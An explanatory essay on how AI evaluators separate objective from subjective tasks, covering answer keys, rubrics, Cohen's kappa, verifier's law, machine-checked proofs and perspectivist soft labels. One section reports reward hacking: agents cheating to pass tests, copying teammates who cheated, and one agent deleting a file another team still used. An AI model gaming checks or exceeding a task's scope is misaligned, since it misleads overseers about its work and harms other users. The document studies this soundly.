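# Objective and subjective tasks in AI evaluation, and how to assess tasks with many defensible answers

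## What AI evaluators mean by objective and subjective tasks

AI evaluation is the practice of testing AI systems to learn what they can do and how well. Most systems tested today are large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A test can ask them for almost anything, such as a sum, a computer program, a diagnosis or a poem. Evaluators commonly sort these tasks into two kinds. An objective task has a right answer, and the evaluator scores the model against it. A subjective task has no right answer, or none that everyone accepts, so the evaluator relies on somebody's opinion or preference.

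Most people who divide tasks into objective and subjective know that the division is rough, but it still affects whether and how evaluators test a skill, and what developers do to improve it.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation needs an item (one question or problem), the model's answer, a reference to compare the answer with, and a rule that turns the comparison into a score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes this more simply as giving an AI an input and applying grading logic to its output. If the item is 17 × 3 and both the model's answer and the answer key are 51, the item scores 1. For a benchmark (a standard set of items), evaluators often report accuracy, which the US standards agency NIST describes as the proportion of outputs that are correct.

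*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates two roles that the literature often conflates. Annotators label the items before the test, for instance by marking the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Evaluators, in the paper's narrower sense of the word, judge the model's outputs afterwards, for instance by rating the creativity of a generated poem on a Likert scale (a set of ordered grades, often from 1 to 5). Tests with an answer key and tests with rated outputs can therefore both rest on human judgement, but the judgement behind an answer key is made before the test and is easy to forget.

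### How evaluators use the two labels

Software usually grades objective tasks. An exact-match grader compares the model's answer with the key, character by character. A unit test runs the model's code and checks that it behaves as it should. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, asks models to fix reported problems in Python projects and accepts a fix only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that already passed still do. For subjective tasks, people rate single answers or say which of two they prefer.

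Anthropic's guide lists "objective" among the strengths of code-based graders, along with "fast" and "cheap". It also lists brittleness as a weakness, because these graders reject valid answers that do not match the expected pattern. In one example, the grader failed Claude Opus 4.5 on a flight-booking task after the model found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

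A finer vocabulary comes from Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, who surveyed more than 125 evaluation papers and recorded what each one compared outputs with. They distinguish four kinds of reference:

- objective: a fixed value, such as a gold-standard correct answer;
- rubric: criteria that a human or an AI scorer applies to outputs for which no fixed value will do;
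- subjective: people's preferences, moral values or other judgements, given during the test or built into an automated scorer;
- none.

Benchmarking papers made up 57% of the sample and mostly used an objective reference. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, typically relied on subjective judgement. "Objective" and "subjective" here describe the reference rather than the task, so an evaluator could score the same essay objectively with a rubric or subjectively by asking readers whether they liked it.

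Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, apply the label to individual test items instead. For their battery of test questions, they took only tasks with an objective ground truth and left out tasks with several valid answers, because automatic graders handle those less reliably. That gave them 21,996 items. They then had GPT-4o rate each item's objectivity from 1 (surely subjective) to 5 (surely objective). They told it to judge whether different qualified people would arrive at the same answer regardless of their personal views. GPT-4o also rated how ambiguous each question was and how accurate its recorded answer was. The team removed every item that got a 1 on any of these ratings, which was 16% of the battery.

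A researcher reviewed 50 of the items that GPT-4o had labeled surely subjective, and agreed with the label on 68% of them, disagreed on 10% and could not decide on the remaining 22%. All of these items had already passed a screen for objective ground truth. Either the screen let some subjective items through or "objective" meant something different when GPT-4o labeled them, and probably both are true.

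The labels also affect what developers build. In *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, Andre Ye, who blogs as andreiski, lists what people associate with each label. They associate "objective" with ground truth, verifiability, stability and independence from opinion, and "subjective" with open-endedness, taste and vibes. When developers call a field objective, they train on known answers, reward the model for answers that pass a check, and benchmark heavily. When they call it subjective, they model the spread of opinion, tailor answers to the user and measure diversity.

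### Four claims in one word

For Burden and colleagues "objective" means that a reference value exists. For Zhou and colleagues it means that qualified people would agree, and Anthropic uses it for a property of graders that run as code. Put these usages together with Ye's list and the word turns out to carry at least four claims:

- a right answer exists;
- competent people agree on it;
- checking it is cheap;
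- it does not depend on who asks.

All four hold in school arithmetic, which makes it an easy example. In other tasks, any one of them can fail while the others hold.

People can agree on an answer even when a question has no right answer. When people are shown a spiky shape and a rounded one and asked which is called "kiki", most choose the spiky one, no matter who asks, and a program could mark their replies instantly. But "kiki" is an invented word, so neither choice is correct.

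Two strong chess players can disagree about whether a position contains a forced mate in five, even though there is a correct answer and a chess program can find it in seconds. Careful surveyors would agree on the number of trees in a large forest, but only after a season of fieldwork. The number to dial in an emergency is 112 in Paris and 911 in Chicago. Nobody disputes either number and anyone can look them up, but a question that leaves out the caller's location has no single answer.

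These failures need different fixes. If a check is expensive, the evaluator needs a budget for it. If a prompt leaves out a location, the model needs to ask the user for it. If raters disagree, the evaluator may need better raters, or the disagreement may itself be the finding. Labeling all of these failures "subjective" makes it harder to see which fix to try.

### Six prompts

Six prompts return throughout as running examples:

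1. How many divisors has 196?
2. Name a Spanish-speaking country.
3. Is "I hate boomers" hate speech?
4. A patient describes some symptoms and asks what to do.
5. Should we fear death?
6. Write a poem about time.

The question about 196 and the request for a country come from *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* by Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), who treat objective and subjective as the ends of a spectrum. Counting the divisors of 196 is an objective task by any definition. There are nine (1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 28, 49, 98 and 196), and the only possible problem is a grader that accepts "9" but rejects "nine".

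Naming a Spanish-speaking country also looks objective, but about twenty answers are right. A key that contains only "Mexico" would mark "Peru" wrong, while a key with the full list works. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, defines open-ended evaluations as those with many possible correct responses, and adds that this is typical where objective grading criteria are hard to write. The country question fits this description awkwardly, because it has many correct responses but is trivial to grade. Zhou and colleagues' rule against tasks with several valid answers would still have excluded it from their battery. A few answers are borderline, such as Belize, where many people speak Spanish but the official language is English.

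*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) counts hate speech detection, such as deciding whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech, among the tasks that researchers agree are relatively subjective. Yet researchers routinely score it as if each item had one correct answer. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), for example, compares a model's labels with human ones and reports that 86.4% of them match.

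Whether a sentence about boomers counts as hate speech depends largely on the definition. The instructions in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) limit the term to hostile language aimed at people for their "actual or perceived innate characteristics". Nobody chooses a birth year, but people also use "boomer" for an attitude, so it is unclear whether the definition applies. The answer may also depend on who is asked. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that older and younger annotators respond differently when they rate hate speech, which makes the question hard to settle by polling people. Still, even very subjective tasks can have clear-cut entries on which most annotators agree, as *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) points out.

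The patient's question fits neither label. Parts of a reply can be wrong, such as a recommendation to take a dangerous dose, but other parts depend on the patient. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions how much the person is willing to suffer, and whether a day of discomfort is worth the price of a doctor's visit. Two good doctors could give different advice and both defend it. An answer is defensible here if good reasons support it by the task's standards, even if good reasons also support other answers.

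Some answers to the question about death are worse than others, even though most evaluators would call the question subjective. Ye and colleagues imagine a chatbot that replies that the fear of death is natural but ultimately not useful. This answers an easier question than the one asked, namely whether fearing death is useful. A reader can object to that without holding any view about death.

Writing a poem is the standard example of a subjective task. A program can still check parts of the result, such as whether it has the fourteen lines the user asked for. But the line count is rarely what people want to know about a poem, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score.

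### Turning judgements into scores

When a task has no answer key, evaluators usually make one from people's ratings. Several people rate each item, and evaluators merge the ratings into a gold label, the single answer or rating they treat as correct (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*).

The simplest way to merge annotators' labels is a majority vote. If three of five annotators say that "I hate boomers" is not hate speech, the gold label is "not hate speech", just as it would be if all five agreed. Soft labels preserve the difference by recording each option's share of the votes. The result also depends on who is in the pool. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) cites evidence that merged labels are closer to White annotators' opinions than to Black annotators', because typical pools include too few Black annotators.

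To find out how far they can trust such labels, evaluators measure inter-rater agreement: how often independent raters give the same item the same rating. The raw percentage flatters the raters, since two people who ticked boxes at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters label 100 comments. Both say "hate" for 20 comments and both say "not hate" for 60; only the first rater says "hate" for another 10, and only the second does for the last 10. They agree on 80 comments, so pₒ = 0.80. Each rater says "hate" 30% of the time, so pₑ = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance,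 so these raters are about halfway between the two. If "hate" were rarer, with 2 comments that both raters call "hate" and 78 that neither does, they would still agree on 80% of comments, but kappa would fall to about 0.05.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a rater uses to score an answer. For the patient's question, it might include "asks how long the symptoms have lasted" and "names the signs that call for emergency care". A rubric breaks one large judgement into smaller ones that raters can more easily agree on, though somebody still has to choose the criteria and weights.

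Human raters are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares the outputs of other models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using LLM judges with detailed rubrics for items whose answers a program cannot verify, and comparing the judge's ratings with human ones on a representative sample. The value of that comparison depends on the quality of the human ratings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) describes its human ground truth as uncertain because the annotators did not fully agree. When more than one rating of the same item is reasonable, which is called rating indeterminacy, a judge's rating can also differ from the gold label without being wrong.

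### Four views

Researchers disagree about how evaluators should respond to all this. One camp would evaluate only what a program or an answer key can reliably mark. Its slogan is "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task's answers are to check, the easier it is to train AI on the task. Perspectivists think disagreement between annotators carries information, and want datasets, models and scores to preserve it. A third camp wants to measure expert judgement directly, arguing that experienced practitioners can tell good work from bad even when they cannot write down a test for it. A fourth camp starts from norms, the standards that people doing a task hold themselves to and that others can hold them to, and asks which norms a good answer has to meet.

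## The case for evaluating only what can be checked

People who hold this view want every task in an evaluation to be verifiable, so that a program or an answer key can mark it. Their first argument is that ratings are hard to interpret. Suppose a model's average rating for poems rises from 3.4 to 3.9. The model may have got better at poetry, this year's raters may be more generous than last year's, or the model may now write longer poems and the raters may prefer them. If the same model's score on a set of programming problems rises from 40% to 60%, nobody's taste can explain the change, and anyone who has the tests can run them again.

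Having another model do the rating does not obviously help. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), a blog post that sorts tasks by how hard they are to check, gives translation as an example of a task that is about as hard to check as to do, because properly checking a translated paragraph requires translating it yourself. Using a second model to check the first is then circular, because the second is no better able to determine the answer. The post excludes poems and paintings "for the sake of tractability", but does not object to subjective evaluation as such.

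### Verifier's law

This camp's slogan, verifier's law, comes from AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei begins by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

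Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check, and so easy to train AI on:

- objective truth: everyone agrees on what good solutions are;
- fast: checking a solution takes seconds;
- scalable: a developer can check many solutions at once;
- low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

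Wei defines objective truth as agreement, whether or not a right answer exists apart from what people think. The question of which shape is called "kiki" would therefore be nearly as objective as a sum. This definition makes sense for somebody who trains models, since training needs a signal that nobody disputes, wherever it comes from. But it doesn't specify what people have to agree about. Two chess players can agree on what a forced mate is and still disagree about whether a particular position contains one. Wei would presumably require agreement only on what a forced mate is, because a program can then check the position. People disagree about whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech because they define hate speech differently.

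A task's place on this scale can change. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good tests make tedious code quick to check. Wei's example of a partial success is "Name a Dutch soccer player", where a list of famous players would help but evaluators would still have to look up some answers. The request for a Spanish-speaking country is nearly the same task with a much shorter list. So evaluators who accept only checkable tasks can expand their selection by making more tasks checkable.

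Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to check and that models have so far solved them. This evidence is weakened by Wei's own remark that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, nearly all the famous solved benchmarks would be checkable even if models were improving just as fast at everything else. The record shows that models come to master checkable tasks, but it is little evidence of whether they lag on other tasks, because nobody has kept a comparable record for those.

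### How a check trains a model

The law is mostly about training, and the method behind it is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer collects problems and writes a check for each.
2. The model produces several answers to each problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. A program runs the check on every answer and gives a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
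4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest become less likely.
5. The updated model produces new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a model answers the question about the divisors of 196 eight times and gets the correct answer, 9, twice. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. In a common version of the method, the algorithm subtracts this average from each reward, which gives the two correct answers +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25. It then strengthens whatever reasoning led to the correct answers, so nobody has to show the model how to count divisors. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

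Most of Wei's conditions follow from these steps. A training run can involve millions of checks, so a check that takes a doctor ten minutes is too slow. If a faulty check passes a wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely. When every answer fails, a continuous reward can still distinguish nearly correct answers from those that are far off.

Wei goes too far in treating the ability to check solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) estimates how well reinforcement learning could teach a model each of 17,951 tasks from an American database of occupations. Under its scoring, a task that can be checked perfectly but not simulated is no easier to train on than one that can be simulated perfectly but not checked. For instance, a signed contract proves that a salesperson closed a deal, but a model cannot practise on a million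 real customers.

### What a checkable task looks like

*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives the clearest rules for evaluation, as distinct from training. It draws on work on Terminal Bench, a benchmark of difficult tasks that AI agents (models that act over many steps) carry out from a computer's command line. Bercovich wants solutions checked by a program that almost never passes a wrong one or fails a correct one, and tells reviewers to reject any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun".

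A task also has to be well specified. Bercovich offers a rough test for this, in which two experts read the task description and each writes a program to check solutions. If the task is well specified, any solution that passes one program also passes the other. If a reviewer finds a task vague and its author replies that everyone in the field would understand it, the author has to cite an authoritative source.

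Of the six prompts, only the question about 196 clearly passes this test. Two experts could disagree about whether Belize is a Spanish-speaking country, so an answer might pass one expert's program and fail the other's. Asking for a country where Spanish is an official language mostly solves that. "I hate boomers" would need a definition of hate speech that specifies whether a generation counts, and the task would then measure how well a model applies that definition, not how well it judges what is hateful. The patient's question, the question about death and the poem would be treated like the fun game.

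Bercovich, however, wants checks to test only the outcome, not how the agent reached it. If an instruction allows several reasonable approaches, the check has to accept all of them or the author has to tighten the instruction. A common fault is a check based on the author's own solution, which then rejects other valid solutions. To catch this, an author can temporarily tell the agent which method to use. If the agent still fails, the check itself is suspect.

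This takes a lot of human judgement. An author and a reviewer together spent well over forty hours on some Terminal Bench tasks, and Bercovich wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves. Bercovich also finds that LLM judges miss problems or invent them. One judge called an instruction insufficient because a test assumed that a person was shorter than three metres. So this camp also relies on expert opinion, but uses it to prepare tasks before the test, where other people can inspect it, and not to score answers.

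### Machine-checked proofs

The most impressive evidence for the view comes from mathematics. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size *n*. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had suspected that this was impossible for the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations needed for the permanent must grow at least as fast as exp(*k*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some positive constant *k*, which eventually overtakes every fixed power of *n*. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

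Both proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a program check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. According to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), this certifies them well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally require. A few days earlier, Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, whose best-known case concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. That proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which is too long for any referee to read, but the program's check makes reading it unnecessary.

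Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, as of November 20, none of the AI results with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. This may be partly because a faulty proof never gets a certificate, which is the purpose of the check.

These results fit Wei's prediction that models will solve any solvable problem that meets the five conditions. They also suggest that the fifth condition is helpful but not necessary, since a finished proof either passes or fails.

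A Lean certificate shows that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which ranks methods of checking by what they rest on, describes a system in which Lean checks the steps but a language model wrote the theorem statements. The steps therefore get one of the highest ranks and the statements the lowest. This matters little for a famous conjecture, because plenty of experts can read the statement, but the statements of thousands of routine results may go unread.

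A Lean certificate also does not show whether people can learn anything from the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, some with Lean certificates, including a certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" (quoted on Aaronson's blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, 2026). In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher whose 2016 theorem was the starting point for another OpenAI proof presumes that the proof is correct, since there is supposedly a Lean version, but calls OpenAI's account of the reasoning "interesting but opaque". Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas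 for themselves. Lean also cannot determine which theorems deserve the effort.

### Passing the check without doing the task

The first big objection is that an answer can pass a check without being good. Sometimes the check is at fault, as when an answer key contains a mistake. But a model can also cheat its way past a check that looks sound. NIST explains that developers who use reinforcement learning have to design training tasks carefully, or models will settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. This is called reward hacking, and it happens because the training algorithm described above strengthens whatever behavior passes the check.

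In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below come from the tracker and from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

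| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table mean little, since the confidence intervals can be wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. As Faisal describes it, cheating includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected, as well as fooling the scorer. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Grok 4.7's rate of 50.9% means that its passes need a closer look than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which a benchmark score alone would not show. It does not mean that half of Grok 4.7's passes on some other benchmark are false, because the rate also counts crossed boundaries.

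The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, where it looked for runs in which a model broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried this in some runs, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the LLM it used to review the runs may have missed some cases.

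*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the most direct test of what happens when a check alone decides the outcome. It reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they could see others' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate get away with cheating, 94% also cheated.

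Defenders of checkable tasks can reply that these are faults in particular checks, which people can repair. Bercovich tells task authors to ask of every task whether an agent could get the reward without doing the work, to fix whatever makes that possible, and then to rerun the normal solution in case the fix has made the task impossible. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes the cheating itself checkable by planting loopholes in Terminal Bench tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The spread in Gray Swan's figures also suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, since the best models hardly ever cheat.

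Planting a loophole is a good way to measure how prone a model is to cheat, but it does not reveal the loopholes that the task's designer overlooked, and those are the ones that inflate scores. Finding them usually requires a person or an LLM judge to read what the agent did and decide whether it respected the purpose of the task. Efroni warns that both can be unreliable. An evaluator who wants to rule out judgement in scoring therefore still needs some judgement to find out whether the scores are meaningful. Even Lean can have loopholes. Aaronson notes that bugs in its core have in the past allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such weaknesses, though Aaronson sees no sign of that so far.

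### What people use models for

The second objection is that tests limited to checkable work miss much of what people do with AI. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, with data to mid-2025, found that three-quarters of consumer conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Coding, the most common subject of checkable benchmarks, was a niche activity. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, with data from 2026, finds that the share of messages about images and other multimedia has grown to 7.8%, but the same three uses lead.

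Some of that three-quarters of use can be checked. A program can mark the answers to requests for information, such as a train time or the capital of Peru. Practical guidance, like the reply to the patient, is partly checkable, and writing is the hardest of the three to check. The figures also describe consumers, and companies that run coding agents all day would produce different figures. Still, a benchmark that follows Bercovich's rules would leave out most requests for help with a letter, and OpenAI found that writing was the most common use at work.

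*Good Benchmarks* comes closest to an answer with its rule that a task must be realistic and valuable. Somebody must get paid to do it, and a professional has to recognise it as part of the job. Most of the first Terminal Bench tasks were problems that a contributor had needed to solve at work. The rule usefully keeps artificial puzzles out of a benchmark, but it doesn't help evaluate real work that nobody knows how to check.

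A better answer is that the border can move, as Wei's remarks about answer keys and test cases suggest. Developers already try to extend training to fuzzy tasks by rewarding answers that satisfy a rubric. But a person or an LLM judge often has to apply the rubric, so many of these tasks would still count as subjectively graded by Bercovich's standard.

Wei's own forecast strengthens the objection. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks because they are so much easier to train on. If so, a benchmark of only checkable tasks samples the work that models do best, and its scores will overstate how good they are at everything else. Evaluators could avoid this mistake by saying that the scores apply only to checkable work, but they would then have no way to tell whether a new model gives patients better or worse advice than the old one.

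## The case for treating disagreement as information

A benchmark of checkable tasks can't include the question of whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech unless a definition settles it in advance. Perspectivists would include it anyway. If six of ten annotators call the sentence hateful and four do not, perspectivists want the dataset to keep all ten opinions, not just the majority's. They then test whether a model can predict the split, or even which annotators will be on which side.

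### From crowd truth to perspectivism

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) argues that disagreement between annotators is "not noise but signal", though people who build datasets have usually blamed it on careless annotators or bad instructions. Aroyo and Welty asked annotators which medical relation a sentence expresses between two terms. The annotators all chose "treats" for a sentence saying that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence saying that, when antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, people used DDT to control the insects that spread typhus. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since the shortage would not otherwise matter, while a quicker reader sees no relation. The disagreement shows that the second sentence is a poor example for training a program to recognize "treats".

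Disagreement is visible only when more than one person annotates the same example. Aroyo and Welty note that in standard practice, often more than 90% of a dataset's examples had only one annotator each. In their experiments, the spread of answers became stable at about 15 annotators per sentence.

Aroyo and Welty also objected to detailed guidelines, calling their effect "perfuming the agreement scores". More precise rules make annotators agree, but people have to make choices they may not believe in. One set of guidelines required annotators to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington because of a sentence that said she had come somewhere else to get away from the city.

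Aroyo and Welty go too far when they claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". Their typhus example shows only that a sentence can be unclear about what antibiotics do, since antibiotics treat typhus however people read the sentence.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues more modestly that variation in labels matters at every stage, from collecting data to training and evaluating models. Plank's term, human label variation, covers disagreement, subjective judgement and items with several plausible answers. It avoids "disagreement" alone because that word can suggest that somebody must be wrong. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of research from 2020 to 2025, still uses stronger language, tracing the usual idea of ground truth to a "positivistic fallacy".

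The name "perspectivism" comes from *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021). In weak perspectivism, researchers collect many opinions about each item and then merge them into one label, while in strong perspectivism they keep the opinions separate through training and evaluation. The weak form is hard to tell apart from careful majority voting, so most of the debate is about the strong form.

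Basile and colleagues also propose replacing the division between objective and subjective with an "intersubjectivity spectrum", which places tasks by how much people agree about them. They regard both ends as ideals that no real task reaches, because even very personal judgements draw on a shared language and culture, and even a sensor's reading depends on circumstances. Some medical tasks are surprisingly far from the objective end. The paper cites kappas of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting ischemia (restricted blood flow) in recordings of brain activity. HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, has an agreement score of 0.46.

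A spectrum is better than two categories, but this one measures only whether people agree. Pathologists may grade a slide differently because the signs are hard to see, and annotators may label a post differently because they have different ideas of what counts as hatred. Both cases could produce a kappa of 0.25, so separating error from differences of opinion requires other evidence.

### Disagreement that more raters did not remove

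Natural language inference seems much more objective than spotting hate speech. A system reads one sentence and decides whether a second follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Researchers have long used this task to test whether models understand language, taking the answer most annotators chose as the gold label.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement between raters was noise. They took 500 sentence pairs from five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. If people were making random errors around one true answer, their ratings should form a single hump. So for each pair, the researchers fitted a single bell curve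 and a mixture that could have several, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back.

For 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a second peak with more than a fifth of the total weight. Raters split, for example, over whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it with force. Most pairs had only one peak, so the study supports using a single label for most pairs but is evidence against doing so for about one in five.

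People disagreed more when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave them more context, which suggests that missing context doesn't explain such splits. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when people saw only two words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with a whole paragraph. The researchers call this result exploratory because longer texts are also more tiring. But tiredness should scatter the ratings without producing separate peaks, and the evidence for separate peaks was also stronger with sentences than with single words.

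A year later, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 new annotations for each of 4,645 items. The researchers took two-thirds of the items from two standard inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, deliberately picking ones where only three of the five original annotators had supported the gold label. The new majority label differed from the old label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Because these rates cover only contested items, the changed labels make up a smaller share of the full sets they were drawn from, about 4% and 5%.

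Some of the disagreement disappeared with more annotators. Three of the original five thought a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said this did not follow. Such items are a reason to hire more annotators rather than give up gold labels. Other items stayed contested. The new annotators split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding with a huge parachute "is falling to safety".

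The models that Nie and colleagues tested were right about 90% of the time on the items with the most human agreement and about 50% on those with the least. Many of the models' apparent errors were therefore on questions that also divided people. The probabilities the models gave to the possible answers also matched the human split poorly. On the MNLI items, no model matched it better than a baseline that gave every answer the same probability.

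Those models, BERT and its relatives, are now far out of date. Newer ones can reason step by step before answering, but *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, reports mixed results from such reasoning. Simple reasoning helped models trained on human preferences predict disagreement, while long reasoning mainly helped models settle on one answer. Later work on human annotators has tried to find out which of their differences are legitimate. For VariErr NLI (2024), four annotators explained their labels for 500 items and then judged whether each label and explanation was valid.

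### Soft labels and how to score them

When annotators split 6 to 4 between "hate speech" and "not hate speech", the soft label is 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Evaluators compare these values with the model's probabilities. If one model predicts 0.6 and 0.4 and another predicts 0.99 and 0.01, both favour the majority's answer, so accuracy cannot distinguish them.

Cross-entropy can. If *p* is the annotators' distribution and *q* is the model's, it is

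H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

For the first model this gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. For the second it gives −(0.6 ln 0.99 + 0.4 ln 0.01), or about 1.85. Lower is better, and nearly all of the second model's penalty comes from the four annotators whose answer it assigned a probability of only 0.01.

The first model's prediction is perfect but scores 0.67, the lowest possible cross-entropy for a 6 to 4 split. On a unanimous item the lowest is 0, so a model's average depends partly on how contested the items are. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence corrects for this by subtracting each item's minimum, which gives the first model 0 and the second about 1.18. But it still penalizes overconfidence more than excessive caution. If the annotators had split 99 to 1 and a model had predicted 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be only about 0.46.

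Nie and colleagues therefore preferred the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares both distributions with their average, *m*:

JSD(p, q) = √(½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m))

The second model's distribution is about 0.38 from the annotators', and the distance is the same in either direction. For comparison, two separate groups of 100 people in ChaosNLI were 0.04 to 0.07 apart, while every model was more than 0.2 from the human distribution.

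All these scores are reliable only if the soft label is accurate, and with few annotators it may not be. If 60% of a population would call a sentence hateful, a majority of five people drawn at random from that population will still call it "not hateful" about 32% of the time. A model that predicted the population's split perfectly would then lose points.

### Predicting individual annotators

A soft label also does not record who gave which answer. If ten people label a thousand posts and split 6 to 4 on every post, the same four may dissent each time, or the dissenters may change from post to post. Some researchers therefore model individual annotators.

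Xu and Jurgens describe how these methods developed. Early ones estimated each annotator's reliability to recover a single correct answer, so they treated disagreement as error. Later systems process the text once and then make a separate prediction for each annotator. Others represent each annotator as a list of numbers learned from that person's labels, which makes it practical to model thousands of people who each labeled only a few items. With a large language model, a researcher can put an annotator's earlier labels in the prompt and ask how that person would label a new item.

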